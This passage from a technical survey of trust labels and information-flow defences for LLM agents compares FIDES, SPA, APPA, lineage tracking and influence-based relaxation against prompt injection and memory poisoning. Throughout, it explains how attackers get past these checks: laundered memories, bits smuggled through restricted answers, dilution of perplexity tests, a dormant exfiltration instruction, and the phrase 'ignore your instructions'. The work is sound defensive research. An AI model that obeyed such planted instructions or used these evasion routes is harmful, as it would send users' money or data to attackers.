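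Louck also checked whether the judging model had used a poor threshold. With three models, the strictest setting blocked every laundering attack and every legitimate action. The strictest tested setting that allowed all the legitimate actions let through 25.9% of the attacks. No tested threshold separated laundered memories from honest ones, because a laundered memory can read just like an honest one.

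Two smaller tests were closer to normal use. In tasks with several rounds of tool calls, attacks succeeded in 61.7% of 128 episodes without a defence and in none with TMA-NM. With Mem0, a memory product that rewrites what it stores, TMA-NM reduced the attack success rate from 50.0% of 96 episodes to zero. Its labels survived the rewriting because the monitor kept them outside the text.

### Limits of the comparison

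Louck built both the benchmark and the versions of the rival defences. Session-based control scored exactly the same as no defence because Louck assumed that data from memory carries no low label. But Costa and colleagues' labelling rule includes the labels of any stored data that a tool may read, so a FIDES agent whose memory kept those labels would do better than Louck's version.

Lineage tracking is modelled on *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), which records the earlier entries behind each new memory and estimates how strongly each one influenced it. The new memory gets the lowest trust level among the entries whose estimated influence exceeds a threshold. If no entry exceeds it, the new memory counts as trusted. Louck fairly criticizes this default, and Ouyang and Hou acknowledge that an attacker could exploit it by manipulating the influence estimates.

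The main tests use a simpler setting that gives every retrieved entry full influence, so an agent's summary of low-trust material keeps the low label. In one test, the agent summarised an outside document in one session and tried to send an email based on the summary in the next. The system blocked the email because it still linked the summary to the outside document.

Ouyang and Hou also found cases in which their system fails. With the threshold at 0.3, an action went ahead when the untrusted entry's estimated influence was only 0.2. Another went ahead when the system had no record of the untrusted entry at all. Stricter settings stopped both actions. But one of those settings, which refuses sensitive actions based on memories without recorded parents, also blocked a legitimate reminder that the user had saved directly.

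Louck also tested a stricter default for lineage tracking. It reduced the success rate of attacks through the agent's own summaries from 78% to 0% on three models, but still let through 74% of attacks that used a trusted tool. It blocked every legitimate action whose provenance was unclear.

In a further comparison using four published attacks on agent memory, TMA-NM stopped all 1,152 attempts, while Louck's lineage tracking let through 19.6%. Lineage tracking did worst on Trojan Hippo, which plants a dormant instruction to send data out. There it did no better than the undefended agent. Louck explains that the attacker's address didn't conflict with any entry in a trusted register. This result is poor evidence about Ouyang and Hou's system, which doesn't need such a conflict because it checks whether the action depends on a memory with an untrusted ancestor.

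TMA-NM's score also depends on the test conditions. In the main study, the monitor had the correct origin for every item, so refusing the attacks followed directly from its rule. In a real deployment, it may be unclear which stored value the model used. Louck's second study used text matching to find out, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looks for influence through meaning and causes as well as matching text, but it analyses runs afterwards rather than blocking actions.

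TMA-NM also does little about false answers. An untrusted memory can still influence what the agent tells the user, although the system shows where the information came from.

Tests in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* show that wrong labels are more dangerous than missing ones. The tested system treats missing information as untrusted. When 20% of the provenance records were missing, it still allowed no unauthorised actions, but only 81.4% of legitimate actions succeeded. When 10% of the user confirmations were forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and when 10% of the actions had risk labels that were too low, 11.2% of attacks succeeded.

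## The cost of the lowest-trust rule and ways to reduce it

Under the lowest-trust rule, a label can fall but never rise, so an agent that reads one untrusted text loses access to some tools for the rest of its work. Over a long job these losses add up, a problem security researchers call label creep, and the system eventually refuses many harmless actions.

### How one text affects everything after it

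The standard example comes from a version of the high-water mark for secrets that reclassifies files as well as jobs. Somebody writing a confidential report looks up a word in an unclassified dictionary that the whole office shares, and the system reclassifies the dictionary as confidential. It becomes secret when a colleague uses it for a secret report, and top secret when a third person uses it for a top-secret briefing. Most of the office can no longer open the dictionary, even though its contents haven't changed.

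Trust labels move downwards. Suppose an agent starts the day with a context label of 1.0 and opens a web page with a trust value of 0.1 to check the date of a public holiday. Its label drops to 0.1, and with the invented floors from the invoice example, it can no longer write to the calendar, send outside emails or make payments. If it then adds a line to a shared list of supplier contacts, the list's label drops to 0.1 as well. A second agent that reads the list loses the same tools, although it never opened the web page.

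Kravchenko and colleagues prove that, with k ranked trust levels, a label under the lowest-trust rule can fall at most k − 1 times. With two levels, the first untrusted text the agent reads therefore causes the only drop, which does the most damage when it happens early.

Costa and colleagues ran an ordinary agent, which reads every tool result directly, on AgentDojo tasks without any attacks. With GPT-4o, switching on the label checks reduced the share of completed banking tasks from 98.8% to 37.5%, and of messaging tasks from 93.3% to 20.0%. The completion rate for travel tasks didn't fall, because many travel tools accept calls from an untrusted context as long as no confidential data leaks.

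Some of the loss comes from reading data that the task doesn't need. In one messaging task, the user had named the channel, but the planner still fetched the list of all channels, which lowered the planner's trust level for no benefit. *Sightline* and similar methods address a related kind of waste by dropping the labels of inputs that had no influence.

### Dividing the work among agents

One remedy is to give the web page to one agent and the payment to another. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied how much such arrangements can save. They used a simulation that only tracks labels through a network of agents, with no language model.

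A simulated task is a set of tool calls, some of which need the output of earlier ones. Each call belongs to one agent, and some calls introduce a high-sensitivity label. An agent that handles labelled material, even if only to pass it on, keeps the label until the task ends. Most experiments used 1,000 randomly generated tasks of 20 calls each, and the researchers varied the order of the calls wherever the task allowed.

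They compared ten network layouts, most of them with five working agents:

- In a mesh, every agent can contact every other agent directly.
- In a ring, each agent has two neighbours.
- In a star, all messages go through an additional agent in the middle.
- In a hierarchy, they go through managers and a supervisor.
- Five layouts had random links.
- An ideal layout, different for each task, had exactly the direct links that the task needed.

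The measure of loss is

loss = (calls that introduce the high label or run under it) / (all calls).

Excess loss is a layout's loss minus the ideal layout's loss. If 4 of the 20 calls introduce the label, the loss is at least 20% in any layout, because those four calls always count toward it.

With four such calls, the excess loss was about 5 percentage points for the star, 4 for the hierarchy and 3 for the ring, while the mesh did as well as the ideal layout. The results differ because of how each layout routes information. Once a star's central agent has handled labelled material, it can spread the label to agents that needed only harmless results.

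Density is the share of possible links that exist. Across the nine fixed layouts, its rank correlation with loss was −0.96, where −1 would mean that denser layouts always lost less. Nine layouts is a small sample, but the mechanism makes the result unsurprising. Gregory and colleagues suggest that a sparse random network can come close to a mesh with fewer resources, and mention one type that should need 70% fewer links. The five-agent network of that type in their comparison had a density of 0.7, so it had only 30% fewer links than a mesh.

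Going from 5 agents to 20 also reduced the loss, because keeping each agent's context separate slows the spread of a low-trust label. But it also adds links that someone has to monitor. A mesh has 10 links with 5 agents and 190 with 20. Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents, such as a dedicated banking agent, reduced the loss in every layout. In layouts without direct links, however, it increased the excess loss relative to the ideal layout, because the ideal layout's loss fell even more.

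The simulation is about sensitivity, but the algebra is the same for trust, so an "untrusted" label would spread along the same paths as a "high sensitivity" label. The loss figure counts every call made under the label, including calls that no policy would block, such as reading the web page itself. It therefore measures how far labels spread, and only indirectly how many tasks fail.

Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone can't remove the loss, because even the ideal layout has some. They also want mechanisms for safely relaxing labels. For trust labels, that means endorsement, which the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes as permitting lower-trust data to influence protected decisions. The survey also mentions multi-CaMeL, a design in which agents send each other trusted instructions and tool data through separate channels, so the receiving planner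 doesn't take in the data along with its instructions. In the simulation, by contrast, any agent that handles labelled material keeps the label.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

A single agent can use the same separation. Simon Willison proposed it in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern, in which one model plans and another handles untrusted text. FIDES, the system by Costa and colleagues, hides only the text that would lower the planner's label:

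1. A tool returns a result, such as three emails with senders, subjects and bodies.
2. Ordinary code compares the label of each field with the context label. The planner sees any field that is at least as trusted as its context.
3. The code stores every less trusted field under a new variable name and shows the planner only the name.
4. The planner can use the name as an argument in a later tool call. Just before the call, the code replaces the name with the stored text and its label.

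The context label does not change. In the later call, the decision to act has the planner's high label and the argument has the email's low label. This method keeps the untrusted text available, unlike the memory ranking that pushed out genuine evidence from untrusted channels.

Copying three emails into a chat message takes only these steps, because the planner doesn't need their contents. Summarising the emails requires reading them, so the planner calls a separate model that has no tools, gives it a question and the variable names, and receives the summary as another variable. A planted command can still spoil the summary, for instance by making it empty, but the separate model can't call a tool and the command never reaches the planner.

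The third kind of task is harder because the planner can't choose its next step without learning something about the contents of the data. For example, a user asks the agent to check the latest emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to create a calendar entry. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if the same sequence of actions can solve it for every possible state of the stored data, and data dependent otherwise. By their count, 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks are data dependent, compared with more than 40% of the banking and messaging tasks.

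For the meeting request, the planner asks the separate model a question that allows only yes or no, and reads the answer. If the answer is yes, the planner has the model extract the date and participants into another variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

In the invoice example, hiding the email would keep the context label at 0.9, so the agent could still pay the account in the register. If the planner instead used the variable with the new account number, that argument's label would be 0.1, and a floor of 0.6 on each argument would stop the payment. *SPIDES* (2026), a design for web-browsing agents, treats an order or a transfer as untrusted here, even though the value reached the tool through a hidden variable.

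Kravchenko and colleagues get a similar result without a permanent second model. In APPA, an agent starts a temporary copy of itself, called a child branch, to read something untrusted. The child begins with the parent's conversation and label, because a clean label would not reflect what the parent had already read. The child's label then falls as it reads, while the parent's stays the same.

A branch can end in three ways. The parent can discard it and keep its own label. The parent can accept an ordinary result, in which case its label drops to the result's label if that is lower. Or the child can return an answer that has passed a registered check, such as a format check, and the deployer's policy determines the answer's label. Discarding a branch removes only what the child read and doesn't undo actions the child took, such as sending an email.

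Isolation also works only if the agent uses it every time. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, includes a reader of this kind for sorting bug reports that anyone can write. *L3M* points out that an agent that also opens the page itself will still read any instruction planted there.

### What a restricted answer can still carry

Fixed-format answers protect the planner because they leave little room for a command. The reader in *L3M* may reply only yes, no or unclear, and the program turns any other reply, a failure or a timeout into unclear. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so the page's influence is limited to log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits per call. This limit assumes that the call's timing reveals nothing more.

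These amounts add up. A ten-digit account number is one of 10¹⁰ possibilities, or about 33.2 bits, so 34 yes-or-no answers or 21 answers from the three-word list can convey it. APPA accepts whole numbers within set limits, and if those limits allow ten digits, a single answer can convey the whole account number. A thief could therefore use the field to supply their own account number, even though it can't hold the sentence "ignore your instructions".

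Even a one-bit answer can let an attacker influence the agent if a decision depends on it. In an example from Costa and colleagues, the user asks the agent to book a hotel if its rating is above 4. The agent has the separate model read the ratings and reviews, gets the answer "true" and makes the reservation. An attacker who can plant text among the reviews may be able to choose that answer. The planner never sees the text, so the attacker can't make the agent send money abroad, but can still make it book the hotel.

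A fixed format limits how much an attacker can say, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is true. Kravchenko and colleagues note that a compromised child can still pick a false value from the permitted ones. In their system, the value stays untrusted unless the deployer has explicitly decided to raise its label. Costa and colleagues make the format part of the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer while refusing untrusted free text. *SPA* makes no such exception, and the output of its isolated model always keeps the label of its inputs.

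Raising an answer's label is reasonable when the company would accept the action that follows from any permitted answer, even if an attacker had chosen it. Suppose the planner asks whether the supplier's email mentions new bank details. If the answer is yes, the planner asks an employee to call the supplier, and if the answer is no, it pays the account in the register. A false yes causes a delay and a false no still sends the money to the right account, so the deployer can raise the label.

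The question "Have the goods arrived?" fails the same test if a "yes" releases the payment. An answer that contains the account number also fails, whatever its format. In these cases the low label reflects a real danger, so the system needs a better source or a person's approval.

Costa and colleagues also mention raising a document's label after a classifier finds no injected commands in it. They warn that relying on detectors like this can weaken the guarantee. Such a classifier would miss a false account number that comes with no injected command.

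### How much work FIDES recovers

The main results for FIDES are from 2025. The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks completed when there were no attacks, as an unweighted average over the benchmark's four task groups.

| Model and agent | Label checks off | Label checks on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary agent | 84.3 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES | 60.6 | 50.0 |
| o1, ordinary agent | 84.0 | 44.4 |
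| o1, FIDES | 77.6 | 60.8 |

With the checks on, FIDES's task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than the ordinary agent's with GPT-4o and 16 points higher with o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. With the checks off, the extra machinery lowered the completion rate by 6.3 points with o1, the figure Costa and colleagues give in their summary, and by 23.7 points with GPT-4o, which often confused variable names or failed to query the separate model. The method therefore depends on a model that can handle text it isn't allowed to see.

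FIDES with o1 still scored about 23 points lower than an ordinary agent without any checks. When content was hidden in variables that o1 could not query, o1 did worse, completing only about 20% of the tasks.

Some successes were guesses. In one task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden, so the model picked a transaction with a large amount and changed the password without looking further. The benchmark counted this as a success, and it broke no rule because the amounts were trusted.

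The tests are limited evidence about a strict lowest-trust rule for two reasons. First, the tested version didn't enforce answer formats, so the results reflect hidden variables and the separate model more than restricted answers. Second, for most consequential tools, including money transfers, the policy checked only the label of the decision to make the call, not the labels of the arguments. A planner that had read nothing untrusted could therefore have sent money to an account number taken from an email. Checking the arguments too would have blocked more attacks of this kind, and probably more legitimate tasks.

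### Newer results from SPA and APPA

*SPA* does check every argument, and its August 2026 results show a larger drop in task completion. On AgentDojo, with the small model gpt-5.4-nano, *SPA* completed 53.0% of tasks without label checks and 29.0% with them. On the version that spreads each task over several requests, completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. The checks rejected about 53% of runs in the first test and 45% in the second, typically because a plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input.

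Hiding the data caused little of this loss. Completion rose only from 62.5% to 65.9% in a version without label checks that let the planner read stored results from earlier requests. Most of the loss came from the rule that untrusted values mustn't reach trusted actions, and isolating the planner doesn't help when the task requires such a value. Hiding the descriptions of the installed tools, an optional protection, lowered completion much more. Completion was 14.1% in that mode even without label checks, mainly because the system couldn't match the tools it had generated to the real ones.

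*SPA* also ends the request if the checker rejects the planner's first plan, so that an attacker can't exploit repeated revisions. FIDES reports a blocked call to the planner and lets it try something else. The two systems' scores are hard to compare, even on the same benchmark, because of this difference, the stricter treatment of arguments and the different models. For future versions, *SPA* proposes separate labels for fields, separate requirements for arguments and endorsement limited to a particular use.

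Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their July 2026 tests because newer models mostly ignore its planted commands. GPT-5.6 Luna followed none of them in 160 unprotected office runs. AgentDojo's tasks also tend to end with the action the agent takes after reading, so the agent gains nothing from keeping its label high afterwards. The researchers instead used Bench-Corp, their own set of office workflows, and AgentThreatBench, an existing 24-task benchmark on poisoned memory, hijacked agents and stolen data.

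In one Bench-Corp task, the agent has to read a public forum thread about a software problem, post a reply, and then file an internal ticket asking for a change. If it reads the thread in its main context, the thread's low trust label can block the later ticket. In APPA, the agent can read the thread in a child branch and file the ticket from the parent.

The table compares completion rates without and with enforcement. The APPA rows pool three models and two kinds of prompt, one of which encouraged the agent to follow planted instructions.

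| System and benchmark | Without enforcement | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES with o1, AgentDojo | 77.6 | 60.8 |
| *SPA*, AgentDojo | 53.0 | 29.0 |
| *SPA*, AgentDojo over several requests | 62.5 | 35.3 |
| APPA, Bench-Corp | 91.0 | 89.2 |
| APPA, AgentThreatBench | 90.0 | 70.8 |

On Bench-Corp, enforcement lowered completion by less than 2 points. Child branches account for much of that result. Without them, completion with GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 88% to 56.5%, although the researchers ran the two versions at different times. Workflows that suit APPA less well may also gain less from branches.

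Kravchenko and colleagues also ran two configurations of Microsoft's FIDES feature on Bench-Corp. These completed 36% to 46% of the tasks and let through 26% to 35% of the attacks. The researchers set up the policies themselves, and those policies lacked several of the rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as which recipient may receive a document or which step has to come first, so the results don't show that hidden variables are a poor method.

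The drop in completed tasks was larger on AgentThreatBench, where an ordinary agent completed 90.0% of the tasks and APPA completed 70.8%. Part of the gap comes from the fixed answer formats. APPA nearly always failed three of the ten memory tasks because the benchmark looked for an exact phrase, which the restricted answer didn't contain even though it was correct. That answer would have satisfied an employee who only needed the information, but a format that excludes free text can't provide the original wording when a task depends on it.

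## Counting only the inputs that influenced the output

A system can also reduce label creep by letting the model read every input and then giving the output the lowest trust label among the inputs that influenced it.

Suppose the model in the invoice example requests a payment to the account in the register, and would have made the same request without the outside email. The system can then leave the email out of the calculation and label the request min(1.0, 0.9) = 0.9, which is above the payment tool's hypothetical floor of 0.6. If the request is to pay the account from the email, removing the email changes the request, so the email counts and the label is 0.1.

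The average-trust rule gives 0.667 in both cases because it depends only on which inputs were present. When the email supplies the account number, the higher labels of the instruction and the register still raise the average. An influence test drops the email if it did not affect the output, and otherwise applies the email's low label in full.

### How the search works

The idea comes from Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*. Six of the ten authors went on to work on FIDES. Their method assumes that every document the model reads already has a correct label. With ranked trust levels, it works as follows:

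1. The model reads the prompt and all the documents, and writes an answer.
2. The system removes the least trusted documents and calculates how likely the model would be to write the same answer from the rest.
3. If the answer is still nearly as likely, the system removes the next level too, and continues until the answer becomes too unlikely.
4. The model writes a new answer from the smallest set that passed. The system returns this answer with the lowest trust label in that set, and discards the first one.

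The comparison uses perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a text. If an answer has n tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model gives them the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token, and higher values mean the answer was less likely. A smaller set of documents passes if it raises the perplexity by no more than a chosen tolerance, λ.

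Suppose λ is 0.2 and the model gives every token a probability of 0.8 when it has all the documents, so the perplexity is 1.25. If removing the email lowers each probability to 0.7, the perplexity rises to 1.43 and the system drops the email. If the probabilities fall to 0.6 instead, the perplexity rises to 1.67 and the email stays.

The system removes a whole trust level at a time, so it doesn't have to try every combination of documents. With only trusted and untrusted data, one comparison is enough. When labels are sets of possible writers, the search follows several branches and may find several acceptable labels, from which the application picks one. The search is certain to find all the most permissive labels only if adding documents never makes the answer less likely. Real models don't always meet this condition, because irrelevant text can lower the probability of the answer.

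### Results on three datasets

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on two Llama 2 models, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. That model family dates from 2023.

| Test | Measure | 7B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 questions about personal records | exactly the right labels found | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| 647 news questions that didn't need the untrusted article | label raised | 56.7% | 39.3% |
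| 20 agent conversations that didn't need the untrusted result | label raised | 85% | 95% |

In the first test, each question came with 14 documents, each with its own label, so there were 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible combinations. When simply asked which documents had mattered, the smaller model named the right ones for 1.6% of the questions and the larger model for 12.7%.

The news test used pairs of articles on similar topics, one trusted and one untrusted. Of its 3,465 questions, only the 647 in the table allowed a better label. Of the labels the method raised, 22.7% with the smaller model and 18.6% with the larger one were too high, because the answer had needed the untrusted article.

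The first two tests used the dataset's correct answer in place of the model's own. The agent test used the model's own answer, as a real system would. In the 20 conversations where the model didn't need the untrusted result, which is a small sample, the rewritten answer was about as close to the reference answer as the original was. In the other 20, where the model did need that result, leaving it out lowered the similarity to the reference by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

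The best tolerance λ was much higher for the news articles than for the personal records, and values far from the best gave much worse results. A developer would therefore have to tune λ for each kind of text.

### When an attacker writes one of the inputs

The influence test also has a dilution problem, because perplexity averages over the whole answer. Suppose a payment report has 200 tokens, five of which give the account number from the email. Every token has a probability of 0.95 when the email is included, and removing the email lowers those five to 0.01 without changing the rest. The perplexity rises only from 1.05 to 1.18, which is within a tolerance of 0.2, so the system drops the email even though it supplied the account number.

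In the last step of the method, the model writes a second report without the email, so the thief's number can't get into it and the mistake doesn't cause a wrong payment. Siddiqui and colleagues base their safety guarantee on this step. Even if the comparison goes badly wrong, the returned answer comes only from documents at least as trusted as its label. A planted instruction can't get around this, because ordinary code removes the less trusted documents. A system that kept the first report and only raised its label would send the money to the thief.

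The guarantee covers the text of the new answer, but the email can still affect which documents the model uses to write it. With two trust levels, the attacker can only control whether a trusted answer appears. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can add distracting material that stops the system from raising the label.

An attacker can do more when there are more kinds of label. Suppose the purchasing department's register lists account A, and an old contract from the legal department lists account B. An outsider's email mentions B, and the model's first answer names B. The search drops the email because the contract is enough to support B, and drops the register because it doesn't support B. The new answer names B and has the label {legal}. Without the email, the model might have chosen A. The outsider can't introduce a new account this way, but has picked one of the two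 already there.

If n different sets of documents could pass, the choice among them carries at most log₂ n bits from the attacker. That is one bit when the only choice is whether to keep or drop the untrusted documents, and at most 14 bits for the 14 separately labelled documents in the first test. The bits add up over many answers, as they do when a planner reads restricted answers from an isolated model.

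A system can close this gap by choosing the documents without looking at the untrusted ones. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the search is unnecessary when the developer knows in advance which label the output needs. For the payment tool, the model would read only the instruction and the register. The outsider then couldn't choose between accounts or stop the payment, but the payment would also go ahead if the email contained an honest warning. Secure multi-execution, an older technique, works similarly. It runs a program once for each security level and replaces the inputs that a level mustn't see with dummy values.

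Wrong labels do more damage under this method than under the plain lowest-trust rule. Suppose the company's document converter returns the email's text with a mistaken trust value of 0.9. The plain rule still gives the payment request 0.1 as long as the original email is on the list. The influence test drops the original because the converted copy contains the same account number, so the request gets 0.9 and the tool pays the thief.

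### Tracing influence after the run

Later systems mostly estimate influence without having the model write a new answer. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai et al.) presents NeuroTaint, which examines the log of a finished run for three kinds of flow from an untrusted source to a sink: content that reappears in a tool call, content that changes which call the agent makes, and content that returns from memory in a later session.

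NeuroTaint first looks for copied text, then for passages with a similar meaning. If it finds neither, it replaces the source with a neutral placeholder in a copy of the log, and a model predicts whether the agent would still have made the call.

Cai and colleagues also built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted content is meant to reach or influence a sink. They scored NeuroTaint and FIDES on precision (the share of reported flows that were real) and recall (the share of real flows that the system reported). The F1 score combines the two.

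| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| FIDES, as Cai and colleagues ran it | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 |

The comparison is weak evidence about the lowest-trust rule. A program that reported a flow in every scenario would have had a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667, which is higher than the F1 for FIDES. FIDES reported no flows in four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and suggests that the setup didn't work there. FIDES is also meant to block risky calls, so it reports possible flows by design, even if they didn't happen. On InjecAgent, an existing benchmark that counts unsafe actions, both systems had an F1 above 0.99.

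NeuroTaint found every flow that left copied text, but missed 13 of the 200 real flows. Ten of the missed flows depended on meaning, including seven in which the agent had reworded the content several times and two that crossed sessions or agents. In the remaining three misses, the content had changed the agent's choice of action. Most of NeuroTaint's 16 false alarms came from outputs on the same topic as the source, or from facts that the model could have produced without the source.

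For an audit, 13 misses in 200 is a good result, but if a system used these findings to raise labels, each miss would cause it to treat untrusted data as trusted.

Testing one source at a time can also miss influential sources that carry the same information. If an attacker sends two emails with the same account number, removing either one leaves the payment request unchanged, so neither seems to have influenced it. NeuroTaint has this weakness because it replaces sources one by one. The search by Siddiqui and colleagues avoids it for sources with the same label by removing them all together.

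### What survives a model call

*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary programs that call a language model. Such a program fills in the placeholders in a prompt template when it runs. The researchers reconstructed calls from real Python code and collected 8,119 pairs, each containing a placeholder's content and the model's output.

The PRISM classification has 25 labels along two dimensions. One is how much of the content survives: the exact words, the meaning, a summary, a single signal such as a score, or nothing. The other is the form of the output, which can be prose, structured data or something executable. The form matters because a command that does nothing by itself in a sentence may run if it ends up in a tool call.

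Four labels mean that the content didn't reach the output: the model ignored it, lacked context, lacked the ability to use it, or refused. In 7.0% of the pairs, only these labels applied. For programs like these, dropping inputs that didn't influence the output would remove few trust labels, because developers mostly put text into a prompt when the task needs it. An agent that collects search results probably reads more irrelevant text than these programs do.

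The researchers then used PRISM to predict whether an attacker's content could reach a dangerous function, such as one that runs code. Reviewers had annotated 353 placeholder-function pairs. PRISM had an F1 of 81.7%, compared with 47.5% for assuming that everything flows and 62.8% for the best model without the classification. A second model traced the output through the program's code, so the score measures the classification and the tracing together.

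The reviewers judged that an attacker's content could still reach the function in four of the 30 combinations labelled as ignored. The label describes what the model did with one text, whereas the reviewers considered any text an attacker might put in its place. If one email did not affect the output, that does not show that the next email from the same channel can be left out.

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal calculations instead. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, attention carries information from one position in the text to another. Sightline records how strongly the output's positions attend to each input, and learns from labelled examples to distinguish inputs the model used from those it only read. When content appeared twice in the prompt, Sightline separated used inputs from unused ones almost perfectly, while removing one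 input at a time did little better than chance on some models.

The developer sets what share of real flows Sightline may miss. With a target of 1%, it missed about 1% and removed between 43.9% and 65.6% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack got past the integrity policy. The 1% limit is an average over calls that resemble the ones used for calibration. An attacker can write text unlike those calls, and needs only one missed flow to succeed.

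### Models don't ignore text marked as untrusted

A simpler way to justify dropping an input would be to mark it as untrusted in the prompt and assume that the model ignores it. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*. They wrote 450 tasks in which trusted evidence determined one correct next action, such as sending a contract to a particular address. They added a statement to each prompt that either supported the correct action or competed with it, and marked the same statement as trusted in one version and untrusted in the other.

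The score for a model's support of the correct choice was the sum of the log-odds of that choice's tokens. A competing statement lowered this score by 2.079 on average when marked trusted and by 1.098 when marked untrusted. Marking the statement untrusted therefore removed only about half of its effect. If the correct choice were a single token, a drop of 2.079 would cut its odds to an eighth, and a drop of 1.098 to about a third.

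Most of these shifts were too small to change the action. Switching a competing statement's mark changed the model's choice in 5.4% of cases, compared with 1.7% for a supporting statement. Across five models, adding a competing statement marked untrusted raised the error rate from 6.7% to 9.5%. The prompts for these figures included a policy explaining which sources could decide the action. Without that policy, the error rate with the untrusted statement was 14.9%.

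A system that drops an input from the minimum because of such a mark therefore labels some outputs too high. The experiments used open-weight models and tasks designed to create conflicts, so the percentages aren't estimates for normal use. The mark was only a line of text, and the results may differ for models trained to treat separate channels differently.

Liao and colleagues also found that trusted evidence can hide the influence of untrusted evidence. In one task, the user had authorised two bags on a flight, while an outdated preference mentioned four. With both in the prompt, a small model chose two. It chose four when the researchers removed the authorisation, and two again when they also removed the preference. Removing only the preference would not have changed the action. A label based on that test would fit the original prompt, but the system couldn't reuse it in a later run without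 the authorisation.

### Labels that measure an amount of information

The methods so far make a yes-or-no decision about each input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing fixed labels with graded ones, which record how much information an output carries about each input. It also mentions two other research directions: measuring how the agent's actions change when inputs are removed or altered, and analysing the model's internal workings closely enough to trace the labels through them.

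*GIF* (2026) offers one way to calculate such an amount, by measuring how information flows from the input tokens to the output with the automatic differentiation that developers also use to train models. A proof checked in Lean 4 shows that the result is an upper bound on the true flow if the model behaves regularly enough near the given prompt. Flows found with a small model also carried over to models up to 200 times larger, so the method may work on models whose internals aren't public.

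A bound that holds only for prompts close to the original can miss influence that matters for a payment. In the *Sightline* paper, Xu and colleagues point out that these measures contain the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the output token. If the model is 99.9% sure of a digit in the account number, the factor is 0.001, and a tiny change to the email has almost no measurable effect. Replacing the whole account number in the email would still change the payment completely. Such confidence is common. For one in five outputs, Qwen3-8B gave the output token a probability above 99%.

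Averaging the amount of information over many inputs can also hide one input's large influence. Suppose one email in 1,000 contains a new account number, chosen at random from all ten-digit numbers, and the agent always uses it. The emails then convey about 0.045 bits each on average, but that one email determines all ten digits, or about 33.2 bits.

A sink could safely use a graded label if the label set a firm upper limit on how much any text an attacker might write could influence a request. If an email can contribute at most b bits to a request, it can select among at most 2ᵇ versions of that request. As with restricted answers, the sink can accept the request if the company would accept all of those versions. With a limit of one bit, an email might determine whether the assistant pays today or tomorrow, which may be harmless.

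The amounts shouldn't become weights in an average, because that would bring dilution back. If a payment request carries 200 bits from the register and 33 from the email, the weighted mean of their trust values is about 0.79, so the tool pays the account given in the email.

Estimates without a firm limit are still useful where a mistake doesn't raise a label. They can help an investigator decide which documents to read first after an incident. A system could also use them to choose which inputs to drop before the model writes a new answer, as in the method of Siddiqui and colleagues. A bad estimate would make the answer worse, but it would still contain nothing from the dropped inputs.

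## When agreement between sources should raise trust

Under the lowest-trust rule, an extra input can only lower an output's label or leave it unchanged. That suits a payment request, which needs a decision to pay, a sum and an account number, because a fault in any of them makes the payment wrong. It doesn't suit a single claim that several sources support separately. If the supplier register, a signed contract and the supplier's bank all give the same account number, the number is better supported than if it came from the register alone, but the rule can't raise its label to reflect this.

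### Three sources that are each right 90% of the time

In an invented example, three sources are each right with probability 0.9 and make mistakes independently. Unlike a trust label, this probability describes how often a source is right.

An output that needs all three is right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. If the three sources instead answer the same yes-or-no question and the system follows the majority, it goes wrong only when at least two of them do:

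3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

The mean is 0.9 in both cases. That is too high for an output that depends on all three sources being right, and too low for the majority answer, which is right 97.2% of the time. The mean is correct only for a statement picked at random from the three sources.

The value of a majority also depends on its size. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, three matching answers are right with probability 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.001), or about 0.999. Two answers against one are right with probability 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.009) = 0.9, the same as for a single source, because the dissenting answer cancels one of the other two.

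Honest sources seldom make the same mistake in a ten-digit account number, so matching account numbers are stronger evidence than matching answers to a yes-or-no question. But a fraudster can easily arrange for the account numbers to match.

### One operation for joint use, another for alternatives

*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) describes a way to label every row of a database and work out the labels of the rows in a query's answer. One operation, written as multiplication, combines the labels of rows that the query uses together, and a separate one, written as addition, combines the labels from alternative ways of reaching the same answer.

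Tannen (2017), in *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance*, gives a small example. One zoologist's notes list what cats eat, and another's list the colours of those animals. A query pairs cats with the colours of their food:

| Note | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Cats eat mice | 0.9 |
| Cats eat rats | 0.9 |
| Mice are grey | 0.6 |
| Rats are grey | 0.8 |

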